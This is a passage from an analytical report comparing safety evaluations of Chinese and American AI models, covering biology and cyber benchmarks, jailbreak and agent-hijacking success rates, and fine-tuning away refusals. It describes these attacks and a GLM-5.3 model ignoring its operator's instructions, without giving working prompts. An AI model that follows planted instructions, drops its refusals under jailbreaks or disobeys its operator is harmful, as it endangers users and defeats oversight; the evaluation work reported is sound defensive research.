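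Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated models of the same period using a risk management framework it had written with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. The framework sets yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, and red lines, which mark intolerable risk. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory reported that no model had crossed a red line. It could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line in biology and chemistry, and said that stronger claims would need more detailed analysis of who might attack and how. This finding is weak, but it can't be dismissed as the product of American bias. The laboratory's successor report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers cyber offence at length along with four other subjects, but not biology or chemistry.

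SaferAI's 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2 is the closest to an up-to-date result. The Next Web, relying on TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and dual-use biology tasks. That lag compares GLM-5.2 with other models but doesn't measure how much any of them would help a novice.

There is even less outside evidence on Moonshot's models. OpenAI tested Kimi K2 in its study. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning model that followed, on cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics. The model did well in science, scoring 83.8% on GPQA against 86.9% for GPT-5, but none of the tests concerned hazardous biology. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 covers only cyber.

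### What a high score on hazard questions shows

Multiple-choice benchmarks can help to detect data filtering, but they are poor evidence that a novice could make something dangerous with the model's help. Each question states the problem, leaves out irrelevant detail and includes the right answer among the options. Someone whose cell cultures keep dying has to notice which of many conditions matters before asking anything, and then has to carry out the answer by hand.

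Some of SecureBio's questions make guessing harder by requiring the model to pick every correct statement and no wrong ones. With five statements there are 31 possible selections, so a guesser would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on a question with four options. This makes the questions a cleaner test of knowledge, but they still test only knowledge.

OpenAI's results show that a model's knowledge can exceed its ability to give practical help. The retrained gpt-oss beat the expert baseline on the long written questions but fell short of experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even after OpenAI built a special dataset to improve that skill.

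SecureBio's tests that give a model tools and a job to finish come closer to measuring practical help. In its April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5, one set of tasks covered designing DNA fragments, avoiding the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot. The model beat the median human expert on these tasks. Some of its failures were unrelated to biology, such as a badly indented Python script, so the scores reflect both biological skill and general computer skills. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* (2026) lists understanding how advances in AI translate into actual risk as a goal for the coming year.

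The most direct evidence would come from an uplift trial, in which one group attempts laboratory work with a model's help and another attempts it without. None of the evaluations of Chinese models described above is an uplift trial.

Refusals can also distort comparisons between Chinese and American models. SecureBio found that Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions in a test on dangerous human pathogens, yet scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. If testers count refusals as wrong, a model that answers everything can outscore a more knowledgeable model that refuses. SecureBio therefore publishes scores that exclude refusals. These scores are the relevant ones for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads it can remove its refusals.

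### What the official testers have not published on biology

CAISI asks Chinese models sensitive biological questions but does not report whether the answers are correct. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI describes its biology benchmark as measuring compliance and detail, "not accuracy", so a wrong answer would score about as well as an equally detailed correct one. UK AISI's published comparison of open and closed models covers only cyber, and it warns readers not to infer anything about other abilities from the results.

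To detect filtering, outsiders need to compare a model's accuracy on hazardous questions with its accuracy on ordinary science, but CAISI publishes only the ordinary science scores. On GPQA, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90.4%, close to GPT-5.5's 95.5%. There may be good reasons not to publish the hazardous-question scores, since a public table showing which downloadable model knows most about dangerous viruses would also help malicious people choose one.

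In OpenAI's study, the Chinese models scored close to gpt-oss, even though OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining text. Either the filter did little, or these tests do not measure the knowledge it removed. Similar scores therefore do not show that the Chinese developers left the material in.

### Short hacking tasks and long attacks

UK AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A technically minded beginner could attempt the easiest 18, while the hardest eight call for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which American companies had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In 2025 UK AISI had measured gaps of six to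 ten months between open and closed models.

UK AISI says GLM-5.2's match held at all four difficulty levels. The expert-level result is much less certain than the average because it comes from only eight tasks.

The institute also runs cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. The main one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody defends it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not a frontier model even when it came out. So V4-Pro, which was five months behind on short tasks, was further behind on long ones. UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model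 stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

The open models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, one full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times, but the extra attempts would help only with steps the model sometimes gets right.

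Kimi K3 did better than either. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested it in July 2026 on The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 flaws, all in the software Chrome uses to run web code.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
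| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | None reported | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the average ExploitBench result for American models and GLM-5.2's result of zero. Kimi K3 got partway to exploiting many flaws but never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

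CAISI's documents give GLM-5.2 two slightly different scores on ExploitBench, 21.4% in its separate report on the model and 24% in the joint assessment, which matches Z.ai's own figure. Neither document explains the difference. CAISI got the 21.4% score using its own reimplementation of the benchmark with a limit of 300 messages per task, and settings like these can easily move a score by a few points. The gap is too small to affect the ranking, but it is a reason not to read much into differences of two or three points between models that different people tested.

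The single complete attack is harder to interpret. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and about 90% in 22. In a real network, however, failed attempts can alert defenders, and the test range imposes no penalty for setting off alarms. Wallace and colleagues similarly argue that, for gpt-oss, hundreds of retries may be feasible for someone searching open-source code in private but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

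The average step is only a rough measure of progress. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. A model at step 17 has therefore done less than half the work, even though it is more than halfway through the steps.

The security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.2 struggled with multi-stage attacks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model solved three self-contained technical tasks but none of the multi-stage scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, though it often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in. Irregular placed its overall ability in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but found it less reliable. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model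 Irregular had tested to succeed on any of CyScenarioBench. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had solved any of it. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 produced a verified result in Irregular's hardest suite, which requires new research on real targets.

OpenAI saw much the same in gpt-oss a year earlier. Most of the model's failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too soon, and few came from a lack of security knowledge. If that also holds for the Chinese models, their hacking will improve as they get better at long office and coding tasks, even if no one trains them to hack.

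### The software around the model

All these results also depend on the harness around the model. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) describes Atuin, a system that coordinates several specialised agents to find and reproduce software flaws. With GLM-5.2, Atuin solved 84.8% of CyberGym tasks, compared with the 77.2% that Z.ai reported for the model. Atuin had already reached 84.0% with the older GLM-5.1, so at this level of performance the harness contributed more than the newer model did.

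With a good harness, GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Z.ai later reported for GLM-5.3. Axios notes that GLM-5.3's score was ahead of that of Anthropic's Fable 5.

Commercial security tests show the same effect. eWeek reports a test by the security company Semgrep on a common type of web flaw, in which a site lets users reach other people's records by changing an identifier. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, and Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%. In a test by Graphistry, another security company, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, while Claude Opus inside Graphistry's software solved 35. GLM-5.2 was the best open model in that test.

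UK AISI and CAISI mostly use simple, standard harnesses so that every model faces the same conditions. This makes rankings fair but probably underestimates what a determined attacker could achieve, a limitation UK AISI acknowledges in its own set-up.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI's best-known number is that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the American frontier by about eight months. To get it, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a pupil with one ability score and each task as a question with one difficulty score, and estimates all the scores together from which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, the formula is

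chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400)).

On CAISI's ability scale, every 400 additional points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would have a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. CAISI then plots ability against release date to find when American models reached the same level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

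The method can compare models that took different tests and can estimate missing results. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks in its hacking benchmark, CTF-Archive, so the 32% it reports for the full set is an estimate. CTF-Archive was the only hacking test in the evaluation, and cyber made up a fifth of the total weight, with the rest going to software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The eight-month lag therefore describes general ability and does not show how far V4 Pro trails in hacking.

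| Tester and model | What it measured | Closed models with similar scores | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI, GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
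| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability in five fields | GPT-5 | 8 months |

The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, even though they used different tasks. That agreement is better evidence than either estimate alone.

A single ability score obscures differences between kinds of tasks. V4-Pro, for example, did respectably on short tasks but poorly on long attacks. Kimi K3's place on CAISI's cyber chart is especially uncertain because it is based only on ExploitBench.

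A lag in months is also a poor measure of the size of a gap when the frontier is moving quickly. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in June 2026, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview had appeared in the meantime and scored 57.2% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, against GLM-5.2's 21.4%. UK AISI cautions that it can't use its estimate to predict whether open models will repeat that jump. Z.ai's own figure of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in August would put an open model close to Mythos Preview about four months after UK AISI recorded the jump. Z.ai and CAISI may have run the benchmark differently, so the comparison is rough.

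Danger can also rise while the lag stays the same. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring freely available models to a high-risk level.

### The dispute over private benchmarks

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro closer to the American frontier than CAISI's do. By CAISI's reading, the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report would put the model about two months behind, level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Much of the difference comes from tests that outsiders can't fully inspect. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation mostly keeps private, the scores were 46% and 79%. On public tests of science and mathematics, V4 Pro was much closer to GPT-5.5, and sometimes level with it.

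The objection to CAISI's private tests is that outsiders can't check whether they are fair, and that CAISI belongs to a government competing with China. For example, CAISI might unintentionally design a test that suits the way American companies train their models.

Part of CAISI's reply is that contamination is much less likely when the questions are private. CAISI also says it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results. To check that it was running V4 Pro properly, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA.

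These answers respond well to the suspicion that CAISI picked tests to embarrass DeepSeek, but less well to the suspicion that the tests themselves are biased. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a full description of PortBench, which would help with the second suspicion. Having a tester whom both sides trust run the private questions would help more.

The dispute matters little for hacking, because CTF-Archive and ExploitBench are both public and GLM-5.2 trails the leading American models on each. It scored 39.3% against 70.5% for GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive, and 21.4% against 40.7% on ExploitBench.

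CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. The results fairly measure what each model can do, but they overstate the advantage available to an ordinary attacker who uses the American models through their normal websites.

### Why Kimi K3 might be weak at exploits

Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but failed to finish a single exploit. The Decoder suggests this could be a result of distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve K3. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced attack techniques, so answers collected from its models would include plenty of programming but very little exploit development. A model trained on them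 might gain Fable's coding skills but not its ability to develop exploits.

Chinese developers have faced the same accusation before. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

The explanation is plausible but unproven, and K3's scores support it only weakly, because a model given little practice at writing exploits would show the same pattern. Practice seems to matter a lot, since post-training alone more than doubled Z.ai's ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Irregular also found K3 particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack by adapting public techniques. That is odd if K3's training lacked offensive material, but less odd if K3 lacks the persistence and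 precision that the last stage of an exploit requires.

If the distillation account is right, K3 should be weak wherever Anthropic's classifiers block answers, including on dangerous biology, and strong on neighbouring subjects. Filtering hazardous data out of the training set would produce the same pattern, so a tester who found it could not conclude that the developer had taken a precaution.

### Reported use by attackers

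CrowdStrike's October 2026 report, the best known on real misuse, describes how hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson add that DeepSeek's models have been particularly popular with hackers.

DeepSeek V4-Pro stalled early in UK AISI's simulated attacks, and older DeepSeek models scored lower still on hacking tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, CAISI recorded 40.0% for V3.1 and 73.5% for GPT-5. But attackers may not need the best model available, because much of their work consists of small jobs, such as writing a script or a convincing email, that a middling model can do well. Low price probably matters to them too.

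The account omits which version of DeepSeek's model the hackers used, whether the attacks succeeded, and what the model contributed to them. How much the hackers gained from DeepSeek depends on whether they could have done the same work with another model or without any.

It also doesn't say whether the hackers used DeepSeek's online service or private copies of the model. If they used private copies, DeepSeek would have no records of their requests, and investigators would have to work out the model's role from whatever the hackers left behind.

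## How well the safeguards hold

DeepSeek's models tend to refuse openly malicious requests, but outside testers have got past those refusals nearly every time they tried. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resists jailbreaks better, yet it helps with offensive hacking when the user doesn't mention a malicious purpose. Neither result matters much for someone who has a copy of the weights, because they can remove the refusals, as they can with American open models. The US government's comparisons are a reasonable measure of what the public can get out of each model, but they are poor evidence of how carefully each company trained it.

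### Jailbreaks of DeepSeek and Kimi models

The best-known figures are from September 2025, when CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. CAISI calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so the other two presumably did no better.

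Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that in the full evaluation DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers to requests involving phishing, steps for making malware and other restricted uses in 95% to 100% of tests, while the American models complied in 5% to 12%. The 94% figure is just below DeepSeek's range, probably because the figures cover different models or different groups of requests. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so any filters on DeepSeek's website did not affect the results.

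Fortune (2025) reported in February that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's R1, and that it failed to block any of them.

DeepSeek had improved its model's refusal of direct requests by the spring of 2026. V4-Pro refused every one that Struppek and colleagues made about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. But when the researchers tried three kinds of attack, the model answered between 98% and 100% of the requests in every domain. The attacks took them about 15 minutes, 45 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare. The quickest was a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for an earlier model, V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro unchanged.

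Struppek and colleagues ran all of this through DeepSeek's own API, which makes the result more damaging than CAISI's. The usual excuse for open-weight models is that developers can't patch downloaded copies, but DeepSeek can block a publicly known jailbreak on its own service, and it evidently had not. The study covers only V4-Pro, though, so it doesn't show how an American model would have done in the same researchers' tests.

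The evidence on Moonshot's models is more limited. Mint reports that Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, jailbroke Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm in July 2026. The models then discussed biological weapons and assassinations, and offered recommendations and further ideas of their own. Mindgard also warned that hackers might use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on computers connected to it. Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and talking to Mindgard, and that it welcomed third-party testing.

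Mindgard did not establish whether the information about weapons would work, a common gap in jailbreak studies. A model may comply and still give a vague or mistaken answer. Struppek and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring V4-Pro's ordinary ability in biology, chemistry and coding while it was under attack. The model kept nearly all of that ability, although this doesn't prove that any particular answer about a weapon was correct.

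### What GLM-5.2 refuses and what it does not

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards in July 2026 in three ways.

The first was a set of 30 requests for help with hacking, such as developing attack code, sabotage and getting around common defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cyber tasks also have legitimate uses. CAISI made each request plainly, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model being tested. GLM-5.2 refused most requests both with and without the jailbreak. The jailbreak also tended to reduce the relevant detail in its answers, so even successful attacks often produced less useful answers.

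The second was a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but far more than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI again judged it moderately robust to public jailbreaks.

The third was a set of ten exploit-development tasks from ExploitBench. CAISI counted how many messages a model completed before it began to refuse, up to a limit of 300. GLM-5.2 never refused.

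These tests are small, so the direction of their results is more reliable than the exact figures. Zero refusals in ten tasks is statistically consistent with a refusal rate as high as 25%, and in a test of 30 requests, one more answer moves the compliance rate by more than three percentage points.

SaferAI saw no refusals when it gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive cyber and dual-use biology, whereas CAISI saw many. The results differ mostly because the two made different kinds of requests. Refusal training teaches a model to react to signs of harm in the request. A message announcing an intention to sabotage a company contains such a sign, but a task that supplies a faulty program and asks for a working exploit does not, because penetration testers do this for a living. CAISI saw both refusals and compliance in a single model, and likewise concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent help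 with offensive cyber tasks when the request lacks "overtly malicious framing".

The explanation is less certain for biology. SaferAI's tasks were dual-use, while CAISI describes its questions as sensitive, which suggests that CAISI's were more closely related to weapons. Neither set is public, so outsiders can't check whether this accounts for the whole difference.

A model that refuses every neutrally worded hacking task protects against attackers but also blocks researchers and defenders with honest reasons for asking. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. A company that hosts its model can reduce the problem by checking who its customers are and giving vetted defenders wider access. The publisher of open weights has to choose one behaviour for everyone, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 seems to help with these tasks.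 Whether Z.ai intended this is unclear, since it reported no safeguard results for the model.

Later models behave similarly. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August after its two-week review, also refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards with relatively simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that finding, but the finding is consistent with the others.

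| Model | Tester | Openly malicious requests | With a jailbreak | Technical hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | CAISI, September 2025 | No figure in CAISI's summary | 94% answered | No figure in CAISI's summary |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Struppek and colleagues, May 2026 | All refused | 98–100% answered | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Most cyber requests refused | Most cyber requests refused | None refused |
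| GLM-5.2 | SaferAI, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | None refused |
| Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm | Mindgard, July 2026 | Not reported | Answered, accuracy unknown | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Safeguards did not prevent attempts |

GLM-5.2 did well against jailbreaks in CAISI's tests, but CAISI used only jailbreaks that were already public, and only in single messages. Hackers can write new ones for a particular model and spread a request over a long conversation. Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking. Forum talk is weak evidence, since people there exaggerate, but CAISI's result doesn't contradict it.

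### Hijacked agents

CAISI also tests agent hijacking, in which, as NIST explains, someone else plants instructions that make an AI agent act against its own user. This differs from a jailbreak, where the user is the one who wants the model to misbehave.

In the 2025 evaluation, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. Ticong reports that DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models. This ratio of about nine is lower than the average of 12, but it covers only one kind of theft and a different version of R1.

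GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on each model, hiding instructions for four malicious goals in emails, calendar events or documents. It picked the strongest attack on one set of scenarios and measured it on another, to mimic a practised attacker. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This second test is weaker evidence because it covered only one malicious goal and one place to hide the instructions.

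This progress against hijacking matters more than an equal improvement in refusals would, because bad actors have a strong reason to remove refusals. The people who run an agent want it to resist hijacking, so they have no reason to remove that protection, and it works on a private copy as well as on the developer's own service.

The view that whoever runs the model is responsible for its safety depends on that kind of protection and on the model following its operator's instructions. GLM-5.3 is less reassuring on the second point. The Straits Times reported that in separate tests by Irregular, the model repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after being told not to. A business that writes rules into the model's instructions should therefore also enforce them outside the model, for example by withholding permissions that the agent doesn't need.

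### Removing the refusals

None of the jailbreak results above measure the effect of altering a model's weights. CAISI tested no model with its refusals removed. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open model, because they measure only prompting.

Someone with the weights can either prompt the model or alter it, and will choose whichever works better. Suppose, with invented figures, that a jailbreak gets answers to 10% of harmful requests and altering the weights gets answers to 95%. A prompt-only test would measure 10%, but an attacker with a private copy could get answers to 95%. If altering the weights worked worse than prompting, the attacker would use prompts instead, so a prompt-only test can't overstate what an attacker can get.

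The bound applies to the model's willingness to answer, not to the resulting harm, which could be smaller than the compliance rate suggests if the answers are wrong or the attacker can't carry them out.

In The Safety Gap Toolkit, Dombrowski and colleagues removed the refusals from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between half a billion and 405 billion weights. They measured effective dangerous capability by multiplying a model's accuracy on weapons-related questions by its compliance rate. This measure was substantially higher in the altered models than in the originals, and the increase was greatest in the largest models. The formula helps explain why. If removing refusals raises compliance from 5% to 95%, a small model that answers 35% of the questions correctly gains 31.5 points, while a large model that answers 75% correctly gains 67.5. Removing refusals therefore adds more effective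 capability to models that know more, and the newest Chinese open models are several times larger than any in the study.

FAR.AI had earlier tried further training on a Chinese model directly. *Illusory Safety* (2025) covers DeepSeek R1 and the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune, or train further on their own examples. The researchers got both the Chinese and the American models to comply with harmful requests, and graded each answer on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer was. A closed model can therefore also be vulnerable to this tampering if its developer sells fine-tuning. But the developer can screen customers' examples or withdraw the service, and nobody can do either for a downloaded copy.

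The clearest evidence that a model keeps its abilities after its refusals are removed comes from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model. Wallace and colleagues retrained it until it almost never refused, and it still scored about level with OpenAI's o3 on biology tests. For the newest Chinese models this is an inference, because CAISI and FAR.AI left the refusals in place when they tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. The supporting evidence is that V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability under a jailbreak and that Qwen2.5 is also a Chinese family. Removal is unlikely to do serious damage, since refusals are added on top of the model's knowledge and an attacker has no reason to disturb the rest.

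The main practical obstacle to removing a model's refusals is its size, and this obstacle hardly exists for smaller models. Few people can run a model with 2.8 trillion weights, such as Kimi K3, and altering it takes at least as much hardware. However, once one person has removed the refusals and released the altered model, others can use it without knowing how to remove them. Eric Hartford, who develops "uncensored" models such as Dolphin, does this work openly and on principle.

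GLM-5.2 resists jailbreaks better than V4-Pro when people use the models through a website. This advantage mostly disappears for someone with private copies of both, who can remove the safeguards. The main remaining difference is then what the models know.

### Whether CAISI's comparison is fair

CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without any system-level safeguards. It ran Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with theirs on, including classifiers for particular subjects. The comparison appears uneven, since some of the American models' refusals may come from a separate program rather than the model.

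CAISI's defence is that it tested each model under the conditions in which people can get it. The public uses GPT-5.5 with its classifiers, while someone running GLM-5.2 at home has none. The set-up is correct for judging which model a malicious stranger would find easier to misuse. It would also be odd to credit Chinese developers with filters that aren't included with the weights.

CAISI's set-up can't show which company trained better refusals into its model. Repeating the safeguard tests with the American classifiers off, and publishing both sets of results, would have shown how much of the gap came from training and how much from hosting. CAISI already had versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the classifiers off, because it used them to measure capability in the same assessment.

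CAISI also acknowledges that testing Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own online services might have given different results, especially for safeguards. The FAR.AI study partly addresses this for V4-Pro, because it used DeepSeek's official service and the refusals still failed. There is no equivalent study for GLM-5.2.

The biology test scores compliance and detail but not accuracy. That is defensible for a test of safeguards, because a model that tries to help with a dangerous request has failed to refuse, even if its answer is wrong. But the score does not measure how dangerous a model is, since a weak model that answers everything would look worse than a strong model that answers half.

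The sharpest critic of CAISI's 2025 evaluation is Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, who calls it a "political hit piece". Several of his complaints deserve an answer:

- **It shows no malicious code.** Hartford is right that the evaluation contains no evidence of back doors or spyware, and that a private copy sends nothing to China. But the findings at issue here concern jailbreaks and hijacking, which need no hidden code.
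- **Its benchmarks are secret.** Some are, which raises the same problem as CAISI's private capability tests. For biology there is a further reason for secrecy, since publishing the questions might help malicious people.
- **It compared DeepSeek with no other open model.** This is wrong, because gpt-oss was one of the four American models. There is a better version of the complaint, which is that CAISI's summary gives a single 8% for the American group and no separate figure for gpt-oss.
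- **DeepSeek had less money for safety training.** This may explain the weakness, but it doesn't reduce the risk to anyone. It is also hard to square with Ticong's report that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If that claim is even roughly true, better refusals were within reach of a Chinese team.

Hartford has his own stake because he makes models without refusals. This gives more weight to his concession that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than American models with heavy safety training. He disputes only what that implies.

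CAISI's mandate is openly political. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China and to assess "adversary AI systems" and any malign foreign influence that comes with them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek results by claiming that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) used the word "adversary" near the top. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that the evaluation confirmed a long-standing warning that Chinese models "are easier to subvert". Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI went well beyond the evidence, which covered three models from one company.

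CAISI is also exposed to pressure from within the US government. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined in the testing unit as national security concerns grew.

A political mandate is more likely to affect which tests CAISI runs and publishes than the numbers it reports. For example, when CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it measured how often the model echoed the Chinese Communist Party's positions in four languages and how often people had downloaded it, but published nothing on jailbreaks or hijacking. Jailbreak and hijacking results would matter more to a reader worried about weapons, and their absence leaves a gap in the record of Moonshot's safeguards.

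The results themselves show less sign of bias. The GLM-5.2 assessment reports that a Chinese model never fell to a public hijacking attack and resisted jailbreaks moderately well, which a body set on embarrassing Chinese firms could have played down. Using their own questions, testers outside the US government, including FAR.AI, SaferAI and Mindgard, also found weak safeguards in Chinese models. Their results do not confirm the size of the gap with American models, for which CAISI remains the main source.

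### American open-weight models under the same tests

The fairest comparison is between Chinese and American open-weight models, since neither group can rely on classifiers after release. CAISI's 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 doesn't include this comparison, because all four American models in its safeguard tests were closed.

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Cisco ran the same automated attacks on eight open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM-4.5-Air from China; Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b from the United States; and Mistral's Large-2 from France. All eight were vulnerable. The success rate of attacks spread over several messages ranged from about 26% for Gemma 3 to about 93% for Large-2, both Western models. Cisco named Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 as examples of models that were more susceptible because their developers had put capability first.

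That is decent evidence that a developer's priorities matter more than its nationality, but the comparison has weaknesses. The Gemma model had only about a billion weights, compared with 70 billion for Llama 3.3, and a very small model may seem safe partly because it follows complicated requests badly. Cisco also sells the testing product it used, so it has a commercial reason to find that models need protection.

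Cisco later tested gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that OpenAI designed to screen other models' inputs and outputs. No version gave adequate protection on its own, especially in conversations. OpenAI doesn't intend them for chat, so this isn't a failure at screening. But Cisco points out that anyone can download them, use them for chat, and train away their refusals.

Hartford recommends screening models of this kind to anyone who builds a product on open weights, and names Alibaba's Qwen3Guard as one option. This is good advice for a business that wants to stop customers from misusing its chatbot, and it works equally well with Chinese and American models. It does not stop people who download the weights to misuse them, because they will not install the screening model.

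## Whether filtering lowers capability, tested on Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

People who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so the case for filtering depends on how much capability the filter removes. Moonshot has published the clearest measurement of this so far for a Chinese open-weight model. It reports that filtering out cyber material made Kimi K3.1 Pro somewhat worse at exploiting software flaws, though the filtered model is still better at this than Kimi K3. Tencent described its filter for Hy4 in more detail, but reports of the launch include no comparable measurement.

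### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

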